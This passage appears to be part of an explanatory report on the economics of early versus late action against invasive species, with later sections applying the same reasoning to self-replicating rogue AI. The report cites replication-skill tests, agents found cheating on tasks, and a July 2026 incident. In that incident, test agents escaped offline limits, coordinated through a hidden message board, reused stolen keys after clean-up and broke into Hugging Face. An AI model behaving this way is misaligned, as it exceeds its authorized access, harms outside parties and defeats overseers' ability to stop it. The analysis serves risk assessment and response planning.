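| After an invasion, such as eradication, containment and control | $72.7 billion | 76% |
| Research, education and administration | $15.6 billion | 16% |
| Mixed | $4.2 billion | 4% |

Prevention may be cheap because one inspection can stop many species at once, so these totals do not prove that managers spend too little on it. Cuthbert and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the gap but doubt that it explains all of it, because damage has grown faster than spending on management.

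Records of spending on prevention are also sparse. Only 24 of the 204 countries in the database reported any, and one programme that monitors invasive fish in Mexico accounts for much of the recorded preventive spending on vertebrates. Customs services probably pay for many inspections out of general budgets that the database doesn't cover.

### The $1.2 trillion estimate

Cuthbert and colleagues found an average delay of 10.7 years between a species' first recorded damage in a country and the first recorded spending on managing it there. Where they found no spending, they counted the delay only up to 2020, which biases the average downwards. Their data also miss programmes whose costs nobody published, and this biases it upwards.

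The delay seems to have shrunk over time. Part of that decline is automatic, because a species whose damage was first recorded in 2015 cannot have a delay of more than five years.

To estimate what the delay cost, they used the model of inaction that Ahmed and colleagues applied to mosquitoes:

1. They fitted the model to the worldwide totals of damage and management for each year, as if management had begun as soon as the damage did. In this version, damage and management together cost $1,449 billion.
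2. They postponed management by 10.7 years in the model and calculated the total again.
3. The difference was $1,247 billion, which they describe as the cost of the delay. If management had never started, the extra cost would have been $3,424 billion.

The first step is a problem because the records already include the effects of real delays. The delayed version of the model puts the total cost at about $2.7 trillion, more than twice the $1.2 trillion of damage and management costs in the database. The $1,247 billion is therefore the cost of a further delay on top of the real ones. To estimate the cost of the real delays, one would have to fit the delayed version to the records and then remove the delay.

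Cuthbert and colleagues acknowledge that they fitted the model as if there had been no delays, and that it is coarse because it pools species and countries with very different histories. A few large entries may also strongly influence the result. Recorded damage in 2004 alone was $217 billion, almost a fifth of the total for all 61 years.

The study also estimates that each dollar of management prevented $53.50 of damage, but its totals imply about $23. Damage was $1,291 billion with $158 billion of modelled management spending, and would have been $4,873 billion without it. Neither figure per dollar comes from observing what programmes achieved. Cuthbert and colleagues say that the database does not adequately record whether the spending succeeded, and that nobody can yet work out how efficient management is for any species.

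### Do countries that spend more suffer less damage?

If management works, damage should eventually be lower where people spend more on it. Cuthbert and colleagues compared spending and damage in records from 102 countries, grouped by decade. Countries that spent more on established invaders reported more damage in the same decade, and spending on prevention had no significant relationship with damage. They suggest two explanations, either of which could hide a real benefit from management. The most harmful species may attract the most spending, and countries that keep good records of one kind of cost may tend to keep good records of the others.

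Bradshaw, Hulme and colleagues (2024), in *Damage costs from invasive species exceed management expenditure*, studied 56 countries between 2000 and 2020. Damage rose slightly with management spending, but spending explained only 4% of the variation in damage. They therefore concentrated on the ratio of damage to management spending. The ratio was lower in countries that imported more goods and services per person, and imports explained about 22% of its variation. They interpret this as support for the idea that management spending reduces damage.

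The ratio is a poor test of that idea because it falls whenever a country spends more, even if the money achieves nothing. A country with $100 million of damage and a $10 million budget has a ratio of 10. If it doubles the budget and the damage stays the same, the ratio drops to 5. The result is good evidence that countries with more trade spend more relative to their damage, but weak evidence that the spending reduces damage.

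Bradshaw and colleagues also measured how each country's ratio changed over time, which is closer to a test of whether spending lowers later damage. Of the factors they examined, including imports, only the share of land used for farming helped to explain these changes. The ratio tended to grow faster in countries where that share was larger.

### Coypus in Britain and Italy

Comparing two responses to the same species removes some of these difficulties. *Population control of coypu Myocastor coypus in Italy compared to eradication* (Panzacchi, Bertolino and colleagues, 2007) does this for the coypu, the South American rodent called the nutria in the Japanese study. Coypus, which escaped from fur farms, eat crops and weaken riverbanks by burrowing. Britain eradicated them from East Anglia, while Italy, where they were much more widespread, tried to control them indefinitely.

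| | East Anglia, 1981–1992 | Italy, 1995–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the campaign | 5,379 km² | 41,515 km² by 2000 |
| Coypus removed | 34,822 | 220,688 |
| Total spending on removal | €5.0 million | €2.6 million |
| Spending on removal per year | €0.45 million | €0.44 million |
| Recorded damage | Not counted | €11.6 million |
| Result | Eradicated | Still spreading |

Panzacchi and colleagues compare the €5 million Britain spent on its campaign over 11 years with Italy's €14 million over six years, most of which was the cost of damage. The two countries spent about the same amount each year on removal. Britain concentrated its spending on an eighth of the area and eliminated the animals, while in Italy they kept spreading and the damage kept rising.

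At the cost per square kilometre of Britain's eradication programme, clearing the 68,599 square kilometres that coypus occupied in Italy would cost about €64 million. Italy's losses and control costs in 2000 came to €3.8 million. If they stayed at that level forever, their present value would be about €75 million at a 5% discount rate, so an eradication attempt would need roughly an 85% chance of success to break even. Panzacchi and colleagues expect the yearly cost to reach €9–12 million as coypus spread. At €9 million a year, a chance of about one in three would be enough.

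Panzacchi and colleagues consider it impossible to eradicate coypus from Italy because the animals are widespread and well established. Rivers and canals also connect their populations. One Italian campaign eradicated an isolated population at Lake Trasimeno, but a similar effort in a wetland connected to the Po delta had no effect because new animals kept arriving.

A series of harsh winters also helped Britain by reducing breeding and killing young coypus. According to ENDURE, trappers had already removed 40,000 coypus by 1965, after the coldest winter in 200 years, but had not eradicated the species. The €5 million covers only the final campaign, so it understates the total Britain spent on eradication.

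The Italian records also show that simply comparing spending with damage can be misleading. Provinces that ran control programmes suffered more crop damage than provinces that did not, and three years after starting they paid farmers 81% more compensation on average than in the year before they started. Panzacchi and colleagues do not conclude that control made the damage worse, because provinces started it only when their losses had become too large to ignore. The same could happen among countries, which would explain why damage and spending rise together in the global records.

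Control can also pay off when it is intensive enough. In Piedmont, north-west Italy, crop damage from coypu rose until 2000 and then fell until 2005, while control effort grew to 7.5 times its 2000 level. Bertolino and Viterbi (2010), in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of coypu (Myocastor coypus) control in Piedmont (Italy)*, calculate that the reduction in damage covered the cost of control. This was a before-and-after comparison, like the one for the spongy moth, so other changes could have contributed. But it shows that Italy's poor national result does not apply everywhere.

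### Removing every new plant in New Zealand

Harris and Timmins (2009), in *Estimating the benefit of early control of all newly naturalised plants*, collected costs from 58 weed projects run by New Zealand's Department of Conservation. Eleven dealt with a few plants or a patch of up to 400 square metres, and cost NZ$1,090 on average, including an allowance for follow-up checks. Another 35 tackled weeds that had been left to spread, and cost NZ$142,000 on average, or NZ$47,000 when discounted back to the date the weed was first found. Even after discounting, late control cost about 40 times as much as early control.

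About 15% of the plants that have established in New Zealand have become environmental weeds. A new plant with a 15% chance of costing NZ$47,000 later has an expected cost of about NZ$7,000. Harris and Timmins therefore recommend removing any newly established plant from a conservation site if removal costs less than NZ$7,000, even if nobody knows whether the plant will be harmful.

The 15% chance is probably too high for a single site, because it counts plants that became weeds anywhere in the country. But a removal that costs NZ$1,090 would still break even if the chance were 2.3%. The comparison also leaves out infestations too large for the department to attempt and the damage the weeds do to native species. Including either would strengthen the case for acting early.

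Individual weeds differ widely from the average. Harris and Timmins modelled a woody weed that starts as a 10-square-metre patch. The table shows the cost of searching and clearing in the first year of control. The cost ranges cover growth rates from moderate (0.4 a year) to very fast (0.9).

| Farthest the seeds travel | Control starts after 3 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
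| 20 m | NZ$100 | NZ$200–300 | NZ$2,000–21,000 |
| 100 m | NZ$1,000 | NZ$8,000–13,000 | NZ$45,000–500,000 |
| 500 m | NZ$28,000 | NZ$200,000–316,000 | NZ$1.0–12.3 million |

Dispersal matters more than growth because crews have to search everywhere the seeds might have landed. Waiting ten years costs almost nothing if seeds fall within 20 metres, so a manager could watch such a weed to see what it does. If they travel 500 metres, control is already expensive after three years. New Zealand botanists discover a new plant, on average, about five years after it establishes, so many managers won't have the chance to act that early. The model assumes the weed spreads outwards from a single patch, so it leaves out the distant new patches that make real invasions harder to control.

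The NZ$1,090 covers eliminating a known patch, which Harris and Timmins distinguish from eradicating a species from a wider area. Eradication requires searching that area and preventing the plant from returning. Many of New Zealand's new weeds escape from gardens, so a manager who clears one patch may have to clear another a few years later.

The department has had much less success with eradication than with removing small patches. By 2005/06, only six of its 134 weed eradication programmes had succeeded. Each of the six dealt with a single site, which covered a hectare or less in five cases and 3 hectares in the other. Five of the six had started within two years of the weed's discovery in the area. Most of the other programmes were still running, so the final success rate may be higher. Harris and Timmins add that many of the programmes probably aimed only to keep an area clear of the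 weed by searching it indefinitely, and that a few had too little money to succeed. *Progress toward environmental weed eradication in New Zealand* argues that agencies should consider the success rate when they decide whether to attempt eradication.

An early start does not guarantee success, either. On Cuvier Island, the department found moth plant, a climbing weed, very early and began eradicating it immediately, but crews still found mature plants every year for the next five years. The ground is so broken that seven people working for ten days can search only about a tenth of the island.

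### Size and speed in 136 campaigns

These cases suggest that small infestations are easier to eradicate and that a quick response helps. Pluess, Cannon and colleagues (2012), in *When are eradication campaigns successful?*, tested both ideas on 136 campaigns against 75 species of invertebrates, plants and plant diseases. They also tested whether knowing more about the species' biology or working on an island helped.

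Only the size of the infestation was significantly related to success, with local campaigns succeeding more often than regional or national ones. The time between the species' arrival or detection and the start of the campaign made no significant difference, and neither did biological knowledge or whether the campaign took place on an island. Success rates did not differ between groups of species or regions of the world.

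Acting quickly still matters, mainly because it keeps the infestation small. Invaders spread at different rates, so a late response to a slow-spreading invader can be easier than an early response to a fast one.

The choice of which invasions to fight could also hide the effect of responding quickly. Managers who respond late will usually attempt eradication only if the invader has spread slowly. A list of campaigns then contains late starts against slow invaders and early starts against all kinds, so late starts look better than they are. Pluess and colleagues recommend concentrating on the very early phase, while infestations are still small. Their result supports choosing targets by size, and the more recent of two new arrivals is not necessarily the easier one to remove.

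### Where the quoted returns come from

Advocates of early detection often claim that it returns $17 for every dollar spent, and attribute the figure to *Harmful Non-Indigenous Species in the United States* (1993), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which did research for the US Congress. A manager cannot tell from the number alone which programmes it covers, over how many years, or what would have happened without them. Anyone who uses it in a budget request should first find the calculation behind it and treat it as unverified until then.

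Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological Invasions* credits the same report with a different claim, that a lack of public and legislative concern about invasions costs the United States hundreds of millions, if not billions, of dollars a year. This is an estimate of total losses, so it could be correct whether early detection returned $17 per dollar or only $2.

Other large returns are easier to trace:

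| Return | Source | What the figure compares |
|---|---|---|
| 17 to 1 | Attributed to the Office of Technology Assessment | Calculation not identified |
| About 40 to 1 | Harris and Timmins | Cost of controlling one set of weeds late, divided by the cost of removing a different set early |
| 53.5 to 1 | Cuthbert and colleagues | Damage prevented per dollar of management, estimated by a model of worldwide costs |
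| At least 227 to 1 | Cuthbert and colleagues | One year of forecast damage from fire ants in New Zealand, divided by the cost of removing one infestation |

New Zealand discovered a colony of red imported fire ants near Auckland airport and removed it for about NZ$1.4 million. If the ants had established, they were forecast to cause at least NZ$318 million in damage a year. Cuthbert and colleagues use the case to show that prevention can save hundreds or thousands of times its cost. But the ants had already formed a colony, so this was early eradication rather than prevention, and the NZ$1.4 million leaves out the cost of the inspections and surveys that found nothing.

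None of the four figures is a return measured by comparing a programme with what happened without it. They also describe different things, so a manager can't use them to rank prevention against eradication. The Victorian curve encourages this ranking by printing its 1:100 for prevention above its 1:25 for eradication.

### Why the ratios run high

Agencies tend to fund the projects with the best forecasts, which pushes the forecasts for funded projects above the real returns. Suppose ten projects would each return $5 per dollar, but analysts forecast $10 for five of them and $2.50 for the other five. An agency that can afford only five will choose those with a forecast of $10, and each will return $5. The forecasts for the funded projects are then twice the real return, even though the analysts were not biased for or against any project.

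When failures are missing from the published record, the return on past programmes looks higher than it was. Suppose agencies run 20 programmes that cost $1 million each. Five succeed and prevent $12 million of damage each, and the other 15 prevent nothing. The real return is $60 million for $20 million, or 3 to 1. If agencies publish only the successes, the return appears to be 12 to 1. If they also publish three of the failures, it appears to be 7.5 to 1.

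An error in the forecast of damage without the programme affects every ratio, including those of the real successes. If the forecast is twice the correct figure, the true return in the example is 1.5 rather than 3. Such forecasts often assume that an invader would spread unimpeded, as in the study of the New Zealand grass. Nobody can check the forecast after a successful eradication, because the predicted invasion never happens.

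New Zealand's experience with biological control suggests that the returns on past programmes are rarely checked. In slides called *The Economics of Weed Biocontrol*, Fowler and Harris ask for the evidence behind their field's constant claim that it is highly cost-effective. New Zealand had forecasts of the benefits for several weeds, including gorse and broom, but no example of a successful programme with demonstrated savings, so they had to use Australian studies. Landcare Research's *How Cost-Effective Is Successful Weed Biocontrol in New Zealand?* explains that sponsors would rather pay for new control agents than for studies of old ones. Later studies come too late to help win funding, and they may show that the original decision was a mistake.

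Some errors make the ratios too low. Most studies leave out damage that is hard to price, such as the loss of native species, and many early removals are so small and cheap that nobody writes them up. A field officer who pulls up a few strange plants during a survey may achieve one of the best returns in the system without recording it. The ratio for a particular programme could therefore be too high or too low. In published averages of large eradication programmes, though, leaving out failures is probably the largest source of error.

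Cuthbert and colleagues propose an international register of management actions that records their costs and results. It would help most if agencies entered each programme before they knew how it would turn out, because otherwise they could still leave out the failures. Even then, the register would not show what would have happened if an agency had acted differently.

### Invasions in the laboratory

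Experimenters can run the same invasion many times and leave some of the copies alone. White and Hastings did this with the confused flour beetle, a pest of stored grain, in *The role of barrier zones in controlling invasive species*. They built 96 miniature landscapes, each a row of six boxes connected by small holes, and put 75 adult beetles in the first box of each. In each of four generations, over 24 weeks in total, the beetles laid eggs, and after about six weeks the new adults had 48 hours to move through the holes. The researchers then counted the beetles, removed a fixed share of them from certain boxes and used the rest to start the next generation.

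The researchers varied the share of beetles they removed and the number of boxes the barrier covered across the landscapes. Removing 75% of the beetles from the first box had little more effect than removing none. Removing every beetle from the barrier boxes, or widening the barrier to two or three boxes, reduced the number of beetles and their spread. Widening the barrier generally helped more than removing a larger share of the beetles, but three boxes worked little better than two.

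The more important result for judging real programmes is how much outcomes differed within each group. In the final generation, every group, even the one with no control and the one with the strongest control, included at least one landscape where beetles had reached the last box and at least one where none had. Outcomes varied most without control, where the total number of beetles varied about a third more, relative to the average, than under the strongest control.

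A weak programme can look successful by luck. Suppose three in ten invasions would stop on their own and a weak programme raises this to four. If ten agencies run it, four will see the invasion stop and may credit the programme, although three of them would have had the same result without spending anything. An agency that manages one invasion cannot tell whether the programme made the difference, and if only the four successes were published, the programme would seem to work every time.

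White and Hastings also cite earlier experiments that used the same approach. In one, also with flour beetles, combining heavy removal with limits on movement worked best, while moderate efforts produced very different outcomes in identical landscapes. Another showed that different harvesting strategies could control a single-celled animal.

Laboratory invasions avoid two of the problems with field records, because researchers can report every replicate, including the failures, and can see what happens without control. They are much less useful for estimating a return in money, because the beetles cause no damage to price and removing the last one costs the same as removing the first. The researchers also know where every beetle is, while managers in the field spend much of their budget on finding the invader. Even with so much information, the model that White and Hastings fitted to the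 beetles predicted their spread well but generally overestimated their numbers.

An agency with more small infestations than it could afford to treat could apply the same method outdoors. It could choose at random which ones to treat, monitor all of them and publish every result. Some harmful weeds would grow untreated for a few years, which could be expensive if their seeds travel far. It would be cheaper for weeds like those in the New Zealand model whose seeds fall within 20 metres, because waiting ten years to control them adds little to the cost.

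## What is known about how rogue AI copies would spread and be removed

A manager could follow the same steps against AI systems that copy themselves outside human control. An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the file can run as many copies as their specialized computer chips allow. Developers often connect a model to a web browser and other tools so that it can carry out long tasks by itself, and call the result an agent. A rogue AI population would consist of agents that run, obtain resources and make further copies without human authorization.

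The calculation needs much the same inputs as it does for a weed, but the evidence for them is far weaker.

| Input | Meaning for rogue AI | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | How fast copies make new copies, minus how fast people shut them down | Inferred from tests of separate skills |
| Carrying capacity | How many copies could find computers to run on | Guessed from economic reasoning |
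| Time to discovery and response | How long copies operate before somebody stops them | Measured in a 2026 incident that involved no known self-copying |
| Speed of removal | How fast people clear affected machines | Measured for a computer worm |
| Cost of removal once widespread | What it would take to clear copies from the whole world | Expert judgement, with no figures in money |
| Damage | Yearly loss for a given number of copies | Guessed |

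### Tests of the skills needed to replicate

*RepliBench*, a test suite from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests whether AI agents have the skills to copy themselves. It covers four stages: obtaining money and computers, copying the model's weights out of the developer's systems, getting them running on new computers, and staying there for a long time. AISI gave the 86 tasks to five leading models. The models could rent servers from cloud companies, write programs that spread by themselves, and copy weights out of systems with simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that financial companies make on new customers, and to set up copies that kept running. AISI judged that these models posed no credible threat of replicating but were improving rapidly.

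AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) tracks progress on 11 of the suite's 20 groups of tasks. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The best models did well at simplified versions of the early stages and poorly at the later ones. AISI still thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete every stage in order without anyone noticing.

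A score of 60% on separate tasks therefore does not mean that 60% of attempts to replicate would succeed. Suppose making a copy takes four steps and an agent succeeds at each one 60% of the time, independently of the others. It completes all four in 0.6⁴, or 13%, of attempts. If its success rate at each step rises to 90%, it completes all four in 66% of attempts, about five times as many.

Whether the population grows also depends on how quickly people shut copies down. Suppose each copy makes one attempt a week and defenders shut down copies at a rate of 25% a week. The growth rate, the r of the logistic equation, is then

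r = 0.13 − 0.25 = −0.12 a week

and the population halves about every six weeks. With 90% success at each step, r is 0.66 − 0.25 = 0.41 a week, and the population doubles every 12 days. Rogue copies could therefore die out for years and then spread quickly after a moderate improvement in the models. This would resemble the lag of a plant that needs time to adapt to a new region.

Only the rise in test scores in this calculation was measured. The shutdown rate and the number of attempts per week are invented. AISI's average also hides differences between stages, and the weakest stage limits the whole chain.

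Agents able to replicate might never try to, and by December 2025 AISI had found no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously. In early 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, studied the more limited possibility of agents running without permission inside an AI company, which it calls a rogue deployment. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal model. According to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, it was plausible that these agents could begin a rogue deployment on a small scale and would have some reason to try, but they lacked the skills to protect it well against a company determined to end it.

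An agent that goes rogue would probably do so to complete a task. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, which discusses the findings, attributes this motive to training that rewards models for solving a problem, or appearing to solve it, by whatever means they can find. METR saw agents routinely cheat on its hardest tasks. An agent that needs more computing power to finish its work could take some without any plan to spread, which would resemble the accidental introduction of a species.

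### Whether lawful users would outbid the copies

One economic argument suggests that rogue copies would never get many of the computers they need. Suppose a server that can run one copy rents for $10 an hour. Firms that run the same model bid the rent up to almost what the model earns, so an hour of its work brings in barely more than $10. A rogue copy can do the same work, but it also has to find clients who don't check whom they are hiring, hide its identity and replace servers that get shut down. If these handicaps take a fifth of its income, it earns about $8 an hour and cannot pay the rent.

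On this reasoning, skill alone would not make the population of copies large. The copies would run only on servers that lawful users did not want, so their carrying capacity would be low even if their growth rate were high. The argument is valid, but it assumes that copies pay for their computers, earn money in the same ways as lawful users and run a model that lawful users can also rent.

Criminal software has usually avoided the first two conditions. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, runs on computers that other people have paid for. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) describes how the operators of Conficker, a worm that infected Windows computers, used it to sell fake antivirus software for $50 to $100. Close to a million people bought it. Lawful firms do not compete for this kind of income, so they cannot outbid a copy that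 earns money this way. A large model is harder to hide than a worm, though, because it needs much more powerful machines, and their owners are more likely to notice that someone else is using them.

The third condition fails if the rogue copies come from a model that its developer has not released. Customers could not then rent the same labour, so the copies might earn more per hour than any lawful user. Even if the argument holds, a "marginal" share of the market could still mean many copies. If copies occupied 0.1% of a million suitable servers, 1,000 of them would be running. Whether 1,000 copies could do serious harm depends on the damage function, which cannot be inferred from market share.

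### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The best evidence on discovery and response comes from agents that escaped their limits during testing. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for ways to pass the tests. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity, and some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report give the dates.

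| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Left a first note for other agents on a shared internal server | Nothing recorded |
| Late May | Reached the internet from tests meant to be offline | An internal team saw it happen |
| June 27 | Probed the internal network | Staff traced an alert to a test run and advised that it need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the shared server, which they had taken control of | Staff took it offline, revoked access and resumed testing on July 7 |
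| July 8 | Rebuilt their message board and reached the internet again | Nothing recorded |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week and announced it on July 16 |
| July 19–20 | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI followed up an alert, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

The surveillance models discussed earlier assume that a manager who finds an invader removes it. At OpenAI, people saw signs of trouble in late May, on June 27 and on July 5, but the agents were still active on July 19. OpenAI connected its July 19 alert to Hugging Face in about a day, but by then 23 days had passed since the June alert, and the whole intrusion had happened during that time. More monitoring would have shortened this delay only if somebody had also understood the alerts and had the authority to stop the tests. Axios' *OpenAI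 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also presents the technical report as a record of warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

The July 5 clean-up was like clearing a weed but leaving its seeds. Staff wiped the message board, but the research model had trained while the board existed, and its agents built a new one within days. Earlier agents had also left stolen keys in storage, and on July 19 agents running on a different model found them and regained administrator access. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models, but it found and shut down one more saved version on July 29.

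Hugging Face discovered the intrusion much faster than OpenAI did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face credits the detection to a system that uses AI to sort security alerts. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, a task that would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had to switch to a model with publicly available weights that it could run on its own computers. A response team that discovered this problem during a faster-moving incident would lose valuable time.

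These dates are better evidence about organizations than about rogue populations. None of the 16 events in OpenAI's published timeline involves agents copying a model's weights. The number of agents grew because OpenAI kept starting test runs and new agents found the message board, so the incident can't be used to estimate how fast self-copying agents would multiply. Removal was also unusually easy, because one company owned the computers that ran the models and could switch them off. Clearing copies from rented servers in several countries would require action by many owners.

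The agents were also easy to notice because they overloaded a server and carried out thousands of actions. A population that avoided attention would probably go undiscovered for longer, so the 69 days between the first note and the July 20 response could be short for a real rogue population. However, OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards for these tests. It later found that the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold under the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. This is the company's own measurement, but it suggests that rogue copies are much more likely to arrive from laboratories than from ordinary products.

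Much of the timeline also relies on OpenAI's own account. The independent groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to cover only July 7 to 13. The warnings in May and June fall outside that period.

The incident weakens AISI's reassurance from 2025. AISI's models had struggled to keep access to computers, and AISI doubted that they could do so in real conditions. OpenAI's agents kept control of a company server for more than a week and gained entry to outside systems that people were defending. They did not have to earn money or pass an identity check, because they used login credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online. The agents also reached private data and credentials without making any known copies of themselves, so harm can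 occur before a population is large. Assuming that damage rises in a straight line with the number of copies could be as misleading here as it is for a low-threshold weed.

### How long clean-up took after the Conficker worm

Computer worms, which spread against their victims' wishes, are the closest measured case to rogue AI copies. Conficker appeared in November 2008, just after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. In January 2009, a third of all machines still lacked the patch. Security companies, Microsoft and internet authorities then took control of the web addresses the worm used to receive instructions. Infected machines kept contacting those addresses, which gave researchers a nearly six-year record of the infection.

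Asghari and colleagues fitted this record for 62 countries with two curves. Growth followed the logistic equation. After the peak, the number of infected machines followed

bots(t) = He^(−γ(t − t_P))

where H is the number at the peak, t_P is the week of the peak and γ is the weekly rate of decline. The fit was close, with R² between 0.95 and 1. The median γ was 0.009, which means that infections fell by 37% a year. They fell by about 23% a year in the slowest countries and by more than 50% in the fastest. Infections peaked around the end of 2010, nearly two years after every patch was available. Asghari and colleagues attribute the peak mainly to the worm running out of vulnerable machines, and not to clean-up.

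Nearly a million machines still carried the Conficker worm six years after defenders had cut it off. At the median rate of decline, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one. The last infections persisted even though removal tools were free and the worm's operators had abandoned it.

Conficker infections declined no faster in countries with organized clean-up campaigns than elsewhere. Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had national centres that helped internet providers warn customers with infected machines. One explanation for the lack of effect is that providers judged a disabled worm not worth the cost of contacting customers. They would have paid that cost while other people received much of the benefit, as when a district leaves a weed to spread to its neighbours. But the infected machines were still vulnerable. Of the internet addresses where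 researchers saw GameoverZeus, a newer and more serious infection, 15% had also shown signs of Conficker, or 6% when they compared the records day by day.

The study measured how fast machines were cleaned up, not the cost, and it does not cover the worm's first three months, when growth was probably fastest. It is more useful for showing how hard such a population is to count. The records show internet addresses, and many providers change a customer's address regularly. In Germany this typically happens every 24 hours, so one machine could appear under seven addresses in a week's records. Asghari and colleagues reduced the error by counting addresses hour by hour. Anyone estimating the growth of rogue AI copies from traces on the internet would face the same problem, and copies that moved between servers would make it worse.

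A rogue AI population might shrink faster than Conficker did. It would need powerful servers, which are run by professionals and expensive enough that somebody checks the bill, whereas home users often didn't know their computers carried the worm. But it might also shrink more slowly, because nobody was fighting back as Conficker declined. While the worm's operators were still active in early 2009, two small mistakes by the defenders let them update part of the network to a version that was harder to cut off. Agents that could change their own behaviour might exploit such mistakes more often.

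### Options against a population that has already spread

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the American research organization RAND, examines the far end of the curve, where copies run all over the world and threaten a catastrophe. It considers three measures that the United States might take alone at short notice.

The first is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics and power grids on the ground. One detonation would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations, spaced out to let the atmosphere recover. The buildings that house computers would weaken the pulse, by a factor of ten if they had metal walls and no windows. Other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for an attack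 and retaliate. If the AI had protected equipment or backups, the pulse might damage people's ability to respond more than it harmed the AI.

Shutting down the internet would slow the copies' spread and make it harder for them to coordinate. Vermeer doubts that anyone could shut it down completely, because it has many independent routes and operators, and the attempt would cut off essential services. A third option is to release another AI to hunt the rogue one, a digital form of biological control. This would be more selective, but it is speculative, and the second AI might also escape control. Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis. This supports preventing such a population from forming, but doesn't show how much prevention is worth.

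RAND also ran an exercise in 2025 in which participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* identified working out who or what was responsible as a key need, because it would shape how other countries responded. The July intrusion supports this. When Hugging Face announced it, the company did not know which model was behind the attack. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. The companies made the connection on July 20, when they found they were tracing the same stolen credentials.

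Vermeer's paper covers only extreme cases and leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre or isolating part of a network. Defenders would use these measures first against a small population of copies, so a model of early action should include their cost and chance of success. OpenAI's response in July shows that a company can shut down agents on its own computers within days of deciding to, but it provides no estimate for copies on other people's computers.

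## What the models would pay for early action against rogue AI

A government or an AI company could keep a team ready to find and shut down rogue copies, much as biosecurity agencies keep crews ready for new weeds. A manager can judge what the team is worth by comparing the cost of an early response with the cost of a late one. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for self-copying AI. The one below uses invented inputs, so it can show which inputs matter most but not how much a real government should spend.

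### An invented escape

Ten copies of a model escape on day 0 and begin to multiply. Like the example weed, they follow the logistic equation. The other assumptions are:

- The computers they could rent or break into have room for 100,000 copies.
- Each copy does $100 of damage a day.
- Removal costs $5 million for the investigation, plus $2,000 per copy to trace the machine, reach its owner and clean it.
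- Once a response begins, it removes every copy immediately.

The table compares a response on day 30 with one on day 120.

| Copies double every | Copies on day 30 | Copies on day 120, unlimited computing | Increase | Copies on day 120, room for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 195 | 1.4 million | 7,400-fold | 94,000 |
| Month | 20 | 160 | 8-fold | 160 |
| Half-year | 11 | 16 | 1.4-fold | 16 |

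If the number of copies doubles every week, they would need far more computing by day 120 than they could find, so the limit of 100,000 determines how many there are. If the number doubles more slowly, the limit makes no difference in the first four months.

Discounting hardly matters over such short periods. At 5% a year, delaying a bill by 90 days reduces its present value by only 1.2%. Leaving the example weed until year 5 saved money because the interest on the flat charge exceeded the cost of the weed's early growth. With rogue AI, a day's delay saves about $670 of interest on the $5 million, while ten copies do $1,000 of damage that day even if they hardly multiply. The manager should therefore respond as soon as possible at all three growth rates.

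Two experiments from 2026 suggest that doubling within days is possible. For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that runs a freely available language model on the machines it infects. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines seeded with common security weaknesses. In seven days it spread to 20.4 machines on average, equivalent to doubling about every 1.6 days. Real networks have defenders and fewer weaknesses, but the researchers also left out features that would have made the worm harder to detect.

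In the second experiment, two researchers at Anthropic tested whether small models could run on cheap household devices such as TV boxes. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, expect that a self-replicating population on such devices might double in days, but they did not build a complete one. Small models made mistakes when they had to carry out all the steps in order. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that stronger models managed it only in simplified tests without some of the usual security measures.

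### What a faster response saves

The total cost of responding on day T is

C(T) = $5 million + $2,000 × N(T) + $100 × (copy-days up to T)

where N(T) is the number of copies on that day and a copy-day is one copy running for one day. The table gives the result for weekly doubling.

| Response begins | Copies | Removal cost | Damage so far | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 14 | 40 | $5.1 million | $0.03 million | $5.1 million |
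| Day 30 | 195 | $5.4 million | $0.2 million | $5.6 million |
| Day 60 | 3,700 | $12 million | $4 million | $16 million |
| Day 90 | 42,600 | $90 million | $56 million | $146 million |
| Day 120 | 93,500 | $192 million | $277 million | $469 million |

Responding on day 60 instead of day 120 saves 98% as much as responding on day 30 would. Moving the response from day 30 to day 14 saves less than $500,000 more, because almost all of the remaining cost is the investigation. If the response took 69 days, as the company's did after the first sign of OpenAI's agents, the total cost would be about $31 million.

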